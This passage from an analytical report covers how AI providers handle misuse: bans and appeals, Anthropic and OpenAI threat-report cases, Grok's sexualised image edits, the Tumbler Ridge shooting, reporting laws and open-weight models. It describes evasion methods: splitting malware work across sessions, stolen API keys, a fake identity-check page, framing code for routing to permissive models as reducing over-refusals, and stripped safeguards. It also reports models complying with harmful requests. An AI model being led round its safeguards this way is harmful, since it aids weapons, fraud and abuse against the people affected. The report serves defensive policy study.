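Banning every account that the classifier flagged after misuse doubled would cut off 9,998 lawful users along with 1,800 misusers. Evidence this weak might justify a warning or a temporary rate limit, but not a ban.

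The provider therefore needs a second review, in which staff or a more capable model examine each account's recent history instead of one flagged message. Suppose this review correctly identifies 95% of the flagged misusers and mistakes 1% of the flagged lawful users for misusers. The provider then bans 1,710 misusers and 100 lawful users, so about 94% of its bans are correct, compared with 15% if it had banned every flagged account.

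The other 290 misusers keep their accounts. The classifier never flagged 200 of them, and the second review cleared 90. Stricter reviewers could catch some of the 90 but would also ban more lawful users, and they would still never see the 200.

The second review also has to use different evidence from the first. If reviewers see only the message that misled the classifier, it may mislead them too. If they wrongly confirmed 10% of the lawful users instead of 1%, the provider would ban about 1,000 of them. Reviewers can help avoid these errors by looking at an account's history and payment details.

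Whether bans are enough depends heavily on how many misusers come back. Suppose 500 new misusers arrive each week, and the provider repeats the two reviews weekly, catching 85.5% of active misusers each time. If no banned misusers return, the number of active misusers settles at about 585. If 80% of those banned return the following week with new accounts, it settles at about 2,900, which is more than the provider started with.

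Bans can therefore control misuse when few people are involved, they find it hard to return, and they do modest harm before the provider catches them. The provider has to change the model or the filters around it when hundreds of unconnected people use the same trick, when most banned users come back, or when a single success would be disastrous. If 20 accounts were seeking help with a biological weapon, the two reviews would miss about three.

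A provider can also tolerate more mistakes from a filter than from a ban. If it used the same classifier to block individual answers, about 10,000 lawful users would still be affected, but most would lose one answer and could rephrase the question. The burden is heavier for security engineers whose ordinary work looks like an attack, because the filter may block their requests every day.

### Notice, appeal and reversed bans

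The 100 lawful users whom the provider banned by mistake need a way to regain access. A useful notice states which rule they supposedly broke, roughly when, whether a person or software made the decision, and how to appeal. It can leave out the exact signal that led to the ban, since a scammer would use that to avoid detection next time. Letting users download their work while they wait carries little risk in most cases, though a provider would reasonably refuse if the files were malware.

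Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram shows what can go wrong when software handles both the ban and the appeal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on the two platforms. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion in March 2026, citing fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

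Meta says its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says older tools banned the five accounts that reporters asked about. Even if the new tools are better on average, an automated appeal may repeat the original mistake. Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She needed someone to ask who had posted the material, because it may really have been there, and a system that looked only at the posts would probably reject her appeal every time.

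The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires most online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, rather than leave them to software alone. A chatbot that talks to each user privately probably isn't an online platform under the Act, so its users may have this safeguard only if the provider adopts it voluntarily.

Anthropic's published figures on reversed bans cannot show how many mistakes it made in total, because it received only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026. A provider can better estimate its error rate by having new reviewers check a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. In the example, reviewers should find about 55 mistakes in a sample of 1,000 bans, which would put the error rate between 4% and 7%.

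### What happened after the bans

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application named a military research institute and proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

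Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a service that retained no data. That same month, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks.

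Despite the bans, the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers still reached Claude through partners that retained no data. The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The original block continued to work, but Claude later helped edit the chikungunya project's research outputs.

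Another case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved one person in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request invented political news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. It banned the accounts and, expecting new ones, built detectors for the operation's patterns. These patterns were unusually easy to recognise, and an operator who varied the batches would be harder to catch. Anthropic doesn't report how long the operation ran or whether the operator returned.

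Banning linked accounts takes more care when people also use them for lawful work. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance jobs. The company banned accounts associated with the group. Such bans are defensible for a small team working on weapons, since its members could have moved the project to another account. They would be much harder to defend if the only link were a shared office network.

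OpenAI's cases concern less dangerous misuse. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts used to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts, which stopped their operators from using them to write more posts. The institute's website dated from February 2025, but OpenAI does not report when the accounts became active or whether their operators came back. The website did not depend on the accounts, because its articles came from elsewhere. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of other people's work.

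OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operators of a Russian campaign returned and that the company banned them a second time, a year after first describing the campaign. The operators had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign on Claude after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service.

A ban can also come too late. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The ban ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the finished system ran on the agency's own computers with a different model.

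Published cases like these show that the most determined operators expect to be banned and carry on anyway, but not what share of banned users return. A provider that wants to know whether its bans work should track how many banned users come back, and how soon, rather than how many accounts it has closed.

### Identity checks and vetted access

Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Someone at the organisation had to show a government-issued identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under such a limit, an operator who needed 29 accounts would need many documents.

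With vetted access, a provider also asks what the person needs the model for. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, let security professionals verify their identity so that safeguards interfered less with defensive work. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. For biology, OpenAI announced a special access programme with GPT-5 in August 2025 that offered vetted life-science institutions a less restricted version of the model.

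Vetted-access programmes let a provider keep strict filters for the public without stopping all specialist work. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 lawful users, of whom 500 are security engineers who need the blocked answers every day. Vetting those 500 and giving them access removes most of the lasting burden without weakening the filter for anyone else. Among the engineers, students and independent researchers benefit least because they may have no employer to vouch for them.

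Restrictions can also push misusers towards weaker models. In another case Anthropic uncovered in May 2026, a researcher in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting highly pathogenic bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's own estimate, these older models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, which fits their limited ability in biology.

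A provider that restricts its model by topic still has to decide which research counts as dangerous. A different customer used the more capable Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Claude helped because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The customer used a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated people, so checking the account holder's identity would have revealed nothing about the people using it.

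Stolen access is harder to deal with because the attacker's requests come from a customer with a good record. One French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacker switched between the keys and mixed the traffic with that of their owners. If the provider bans such an account, it cuts off a lawful business while the attacker moves to the next key. It is better to replace the key and limit where the new one works and how much can be spent through it.

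Criminals can also get through the identity check itself. Another group that Anthropic investigated sent victims to a fake verification page, which passed their details to a real identity check. When a victim completed the check, the criminals took over the verified session. The group also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, but every attempt failed. The security of a vetted-access programme therefore depends on the security of the companies it admits.

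### Changing what the model will do

A new filter can block requests from the 290 misusers whom the reviews missed, provided they use the method it targets. Engineers can often add a rule for a known phrase within hours. Retraining the model to detect the same purpose in different phrasings takes longer, but the retrained model should be harder to evade. A provider can use the rule while it retrains the model.

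Users can get around many of these repairs by splitting a task into smaller requests. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but its safeguards did less well when the user broke the work into smaller jobs across several sessions. A login page or a tool for saving screenshots looks harmless on its own, so the provider has to judge the project as a whole.

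A drop in flags after a repair is weak evidence that misuse has fallen, because users may have found a phrasing that neither the filter nor the classifier recognises. The provider should have testers try new variations as well as the original trick. It should also run a set of lawful requests through the filter to see how many it now refuses, since a filter could stop all the fraud by refusing every request for an email to a bank.

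### Grok's image-editing feature

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, Musk's social network. According to The Independent, on 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature that could alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes. A user could make a request as simple as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the edited image on X.

In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Over a separate 24-hour period, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying Grok images an hour (Fortune, 2026). The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

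The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online harm, made the largest estimate. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images the feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. Sampling error barely affects the total, but the number showing children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for any images the analysis misjudged.

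The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the posts it reviewed. The counts cover different periods, define "sexualised" differently, and do not measure how many images were illegal. But even the lowest estimated share was thousands of times higher than the 0.02% of accounts in the fraud example. Banning individual users could not have solved the problem, because the problem was the feature itself.

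X nevertheless focused first on users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot promised to remove illegal content, permanently suspend accounts and work with the police where necessary. On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but as Futurism notes, subscribers could still use it to undress people in images. Grok's website also still generated graphic sexual images for free.

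On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that this restriction applied to Grok's account on X in every country. A separate block on generating images of real people in bikinis applied only where such images were illegal.

X responded slowly, taking 11 days to restrict the feature to subscribers and 16 to announce a technical limit on what the feature could do. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had already made the problem public by 5 January. If Grok produced the images in CCDH's estimate at an even rate, switching the feature off that morning would have prevented about 1.1 million sexualised images by the end of 8 January. X could have restored the feature after adding a filter.

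The restrictions worked much better on X than in the chatbot. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another, clothed, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so effective safeguards already existed.

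In a second test on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%), down from 82% in the first test. With so few prompts, chance could easily explain the difference. However, the reporters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many images. They had not asked for full nudity or explicit sex, so their results do not show how Grok would have handled those requests.

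The clean-up was also incomplete, with 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample still accessible on X on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it. Outside checks were difficult too, because X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualised images on the platform, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

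Regulators moved quickly at first. Authorities in countries including France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil opened investigations, and SpaceDaily reports that several countries banned Grok. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026*. It then opened a formal investigation under the DSA, announced on 26 January in its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

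The investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform in the EU. Its legal basis is Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, according to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026). The duties in these articles begin before anyone reports misuse, so a fast correction in January would not necessarily have cleared X. The Paypers notes that the Commission can carry out inspections and impose interim measures during the investigation.

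Evidence suggests that X did little to assess the risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the company's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

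The EU case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. That day, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in proceedings opened in April 2024 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in about September 2028. If the final decision goes against X, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The order to keep documents about Grok expires at the end of December 2026 unless the Commission extends it.

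## When to tell police, regulators and other companies

Stopping a user on one service may not remove the danger. A scammer can switch to another model, and someone planning a shooting does not need one. The provider therefore has to decide who else to tell, which depends on whether it has found a dangerous person or only a trend.

Police can act on a report about a specific person, which might include account details, conversations and the reason the case is urgent. They can do little with a report that fraud on a service has doubled, because it doesn't identify anyone to investigate. A regulator might still want to know why the safeguards failed, and another provider could search its own traffic for the same scam.

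### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She also shot dead five students and a teacher at the local secondary school and wounded more than two dozen other people, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). She then killed herself.

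OpenAI's automated systems flagged the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months before the attack (NPR, *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, 2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to act on her posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered telling the police (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). The company banned the account in June 2025 but did not report it to the police.

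O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister just over two weeks after the shooting. Reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral. An earlier company statement, which The Standard quotes, described the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan". A credible plan with no date would meet the threshold in the earlier statement but not the one in the letter.

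The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account that OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT told her the ban was almost certainly routine enforcement of the terms of service, because nobody had contacted her. If that is accurate, the lack of any follow-up reassured her.

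O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

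According to the letter, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months" earlier, so the looser criteria may already have been in place before the shooting. If so, applying them to accounts banned in the previous year could have led to a referral in time. A provider that lowers its threshold should apply the new threshold to recent bans as well as future ones.

Nobody can say whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. Police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. The plaintiffs argue that officers aware of that history might have recognised the need to intervene, but the officers might also have made one more visit and left.

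### The lawsuits and Canada's bill

People present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting have filed more than thirty complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. Altman had apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to contact the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued in California, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

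In December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, quotes OpenAI's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support its claim that the safeguards often worked. They also suggest that its systems had detected many warning signs, though some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with violence.

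The comparison with psychotherapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot provider lacks clinical training and has hundreds of millions of users, which favours OpenAI. But OpenAI's own staff had examined a specific account, so the company can't rely on the argument that it had only statistical knowledge.

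Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to stop the conversation as soon as a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Someone who asked for violent fiction without stating any intention might never trigger this requirement. The bill would not require a chatbot provider to tell the police anything.

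Section 58 would make each provider file a safety plan with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would have to describe the provider's criteria, "if any", for notifying police of a risk of death or serious injury, and report how many notifications it had made and to which agencies. A provider with no criteria could comply by saying so. The government could use regulations under section 52 to add measures for users who express violent intentions. These might include police referral, but the bill does not mention that possibility.

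British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). On 5 December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

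### How low the threshold for police should be

The case for a low threshold is that the provider may hold only part of the evidence. OpenAI knew about the conversations, and the police knew about the guns and the earlier visits. Neither could judge the risk as well as someone who knew both. If a provider must identify a target, a means and a date before it reports, it has to assess the risk alone, while knowing less about the person's life than the police do.

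Suppose a provider's reviewers are left with 1,000 accounts whose users have written seriously about violence, and five of those users will attempt an attack. With a strict threshold, the provider refers 20 users to the police, including two of the five. With a looser one, it refers 300, including four, so identifying two more attackers takes 280 more referrals.

That is not worthwhile if officers visit everyone. But suppose they first check their own records, and find that three of the four attackers have a history of weapons or violence, compared with 2% of the other 296 people. If police visited only the people with such a history, they would visit about nine people, three of them attackers. That is fewer than half as many visits as under the strict threshold, and it would find one more attacker. The numbers are invented, but they show that the best threshold depends heavily on what the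 police do with a referral.

The records check also does harm, because about 290 people who will never attack anyone now have a private conversation on file with the police. Many people use chatbots for thoughts they would not share with a friend. An Epoch Times opinion article opposing the bill warns that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies towards excessive caution. The bill does not require referrals, but the warning is plausible because a company risks less by reporting too much than by missing a killer.

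False reports can also directly harm innocent people, such as a novelist who describes a massacre in detail, or someone whose account was stolen and used to write threats to get them into trouble. Even a correct referral can cause harm. OpenAI has argued that sending officers unannounced could distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm campaigning on the case. Fear of the police may also stop people with violent or suicidal thoughts from asking for help, and a chatbot can't direct them to a crisis line if they never bring it up. No one has published a good estimate of how many would stay silent.

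These objections are weaker against reporting a credible plan with no date than against reporting every violent fantasy. When trained reviewers find a credible plan, providers should probably report it even if violence isn't imminent, and send the referral to a specialist police unit that checks its records before officers visit the user. When the plan is vague, a human reviewer could keep watching the account or offer the user help.

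The Stored Communications Act, a US law on the privacy of electronic messages, lets the companies it covers disclose a message to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act does not require them to disclose it. Its emphasis on urgency may help explain why companies adopted a test of whether harm is imminent. Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots.

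Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold and makes the report compulsory. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a past, present or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety, even if the threat is not imminent. The article clearly covers a social network that stores users' posts, but whether it covers private chatbot conversations is less certain.

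A trend calls for a different kind of report. In the fraud example, the provider could tell a national fraud unit how the scam is worded, which bank it imitates and how many accounts are involved, without naming anyone. The unit could then warn the bank. The provider should keep the account records in case investigators return with a court order.

### Child sexual abuse material

US federal law requires a provider that actually knows of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it as soon as reasonably possible to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. The provider does not have to decide whether the user is likely to hurt a child. NCMEC passes reports on to the police. Since 2024, the largest providers have risked fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones.

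The duty to report does not include a duty to search, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government forced companies to search their users' files, a court might treat the companies as agents of the state, and defendants could argue that the evidence came from a warrantless search. The large AI companies search voluntarily.

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, and Anthropic sent 15,079, about 83 a day. This volume is manageable partly because digital fingerprints can identify known images automatically, and partly because NCMEC sorts the reports. Threats of violence have no equivalent of either, so a provider has to judge what the words mean and then find the right police force, possibly in a country where it has no office.

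A provider can file many reports that are of little use. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had made most of the more than one million AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025. Amazon's reports concerned material found in data collected for training models, and NCMEC could do little with them because they did not show where the material came from. A reporting duty should therefore specify what a useful report contains, such as the source, the time and the account.

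### Regulators: incidents and trends

The main rules on reporting to regulators concern incidents. Serious-incident reports under Article 55 of the EU AI Act must go to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice gives signatories specific deadlines, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
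- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

These deadlines are for a first report, which can be brief. The provider must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

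If a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge happened in the EU, the provider would probably have to report it within ten days of having reason to think its model had contributed. The flagged conversations alone would not trigger this deadline, because nobody had been hurt yet.

A misuse trend alone would not trigger a serious incident report. A fraud that takes one person's home might count as serious harm to property, but a thousand losses of €200 do not obviously add up to one serious incident. Once an incident has happened, the Code requires the report to include any patterns from the provider's monitoring that are reasonably likely to be connected to it, including aggregate data on near misses. The AI Office might therefore not learn that attacks on hospitals had been rising for six months until one had succeeded. Separately, a trend that undermined the provider's case for releasing the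 model would require the provider to update its Model Report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has a higher threshold. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
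2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

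Most misuse by customers could count as a critical safety incident only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. That means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not qualify. A fraud campaign that took $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, a total of $2 billion, would not qualify either, because it would consist of many small crimes rather than a single incident. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it would not have covered the flagged account.

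Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments set its start date at 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report, a shorter deadline than California's, but the amended law largely follows California's definitions and so does not cover much more. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering trends. It included unauthorised use of a model that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. A sharp rise in attempts to build a biological weapon might have met that test, but a rise in ordinary fraud would not.

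| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Is a trend alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Applies to signatories | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No, but an incident report must include connected patterns |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
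| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | No |

None of the three would have required the provider to report the doubling of fraud in the earlier example, however certain it was. A provider can still tell a regulator voluntarily, and has good reason to if the trend affects other companies or if it can't stop the misuse itself. But the regulator could use that report to start a case against the provider.

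### Other providers

Other AI companies can often act on a trend that would be of little use to the police. If criminals have found that asking in a less common language gets working ransomware out of one model, they will probably try it on others. That model's provider can share the method with other companies without revealing anything about its users.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities, mainly where these affect national security or public safety. Online platforms have older arrangements for particular harms. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme lets companies share signals, such as email addresses and usernames, about accounts that break their child safety rules.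 The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist material.

Companies also warn each other directly, as OpenAI did about the Kenyan political campaign that Anthropic then found on Claude. This works well between investigators who know one another, but it leaves out small providers, and misusers are likely to move to whichever service is warned last.

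Sharing information about people is riskier. In the earlier example, the provider wrongly banned 100 lawful users along with 1,710 misusers. If it sent the whole list to four competitors and they banned everyone on it, each of those 100 people would lose access to five services and have to win five appeals to get it back. A company that receives a tip should use it to start its own review.

Privacy law also limits what providers can share. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a provider needs a legal basis to share an email or IP address. Preventing fraud can provide that basis as a legitimate interest, but the provider must weigh it against the user's rights and share no more than necessary. The Regulation also restricts processing data about criminal offences, which could make a shared list of suspected fraudsters unlawful in some countries. In the US, the Stored Communications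 Act may prevent a company from giving users' messages to a competitor without the users' consent, even where it could give them to the police.

Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing technical information. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added legal protection, which lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. The Act covers information about threats to computer systems, such as indicators of malware, but may not cover information about a romance scam or a threat to a school.

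Companies risk breaking competition law when they go beyond warning each other. If rival providers agreed to refuse the same customers, or discussed prices and release dates while comparing threats, authorities could treat that as a boycott or collusion. Each company should decide separately whom to ban and record its reasons.

### What threat reports tell the public

Public threat reports are most useful for describing methods. A bank can learn how a new scam works, and a small AI company can test whether its own model can be misused in the same way. The reports also let outsiders judge some of a provider's decisions, as they did in the case of the biology platform whose operator returned within days of Anthropic's bans.

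Companies choose which cases to report, so the reports are a poor guide to how well a provider handles misuse. A company has more reason to publish a case that shows clever detection than one in which staff saw a warning and did too little. The public learned about OpenAI's June 2025 ban from The Wall Street Journal after the shooting. Some omissions are justified. Publishing an open police investigation could warn the suspect, and describing a detection method too precisely helps people avoid it, but neither reason applies to totals published six months later.

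Providers also lack common definitions. OpenAI counts disrupted networks, while Anthropic's cyber study counts accounts, and one network can include any number of accounts. Counts of police referrals look easier to compare, but they can mislead too. If one provider made 300 referrals in a year and another made 20, the first might have more dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral. Bill C-34 would help by putting each provider's criteria beside its number of referrals. Readers would also need the number of active users, the number of accounts reviewed and the time from first flag to referral. Without those figures, a provider that searched thoroughly and reported many threats could appear more dangerous than one that hardly searched.

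## What an open-weight provider can do after release

A provider that has published its model's weights cannot block anyone from using them. It can still end licences, sue, remove its own download, ask other companies to act, publish a safer version, warn likely victims and hold back its next model. Most of these measures need someone else's cooperation, and none disables a private copy on a criminal's computer. But they can reduce misuse, because many people use whichever copy is easiest to find, and many run large models on another company's machines.

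### Why nobody can revoke access

Deleting a released model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. In April 2024 Microsoft put its WizardLM 2 model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and soon deleted it because staff had not tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded it and shared it again (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024, *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*).

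A downloaded copy of an open-weight model runs without contacting the provider, so the provider has no account to close and no log to search. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a government can run them on classified networks cut off from the internet, without any relationship with OpenAI. A fraudster can likewise run the smaller one on a good home computer.

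Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, so someone with the right skills can remove it, and whoever runs the model can leave out a separate filter. Most misusers do not need the skills to remove refusals themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to run.

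### How many altered models are in circulation

Several studies have counted altered models on public sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face for "uncensored" versions, whose makers had removed the safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) traced how such versions spread. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that were built to depict real people. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counted image models advertised for purposes that the hosting sites prohibit or restrict.

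| Study | What it counted | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Uncensored language models on Hugging Face | 11,598 | 15,461 each on average |
| 10a Labs | Uncensored language models on Hugging Face, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | – |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, to December 2024 | 34,439 | 14.9 million in total |
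| Wang and colleagues | Image models advertised for prohibited or restricted purposes on eight sites, to May 2026 | 23,947 | Over 19 million for the most popular |

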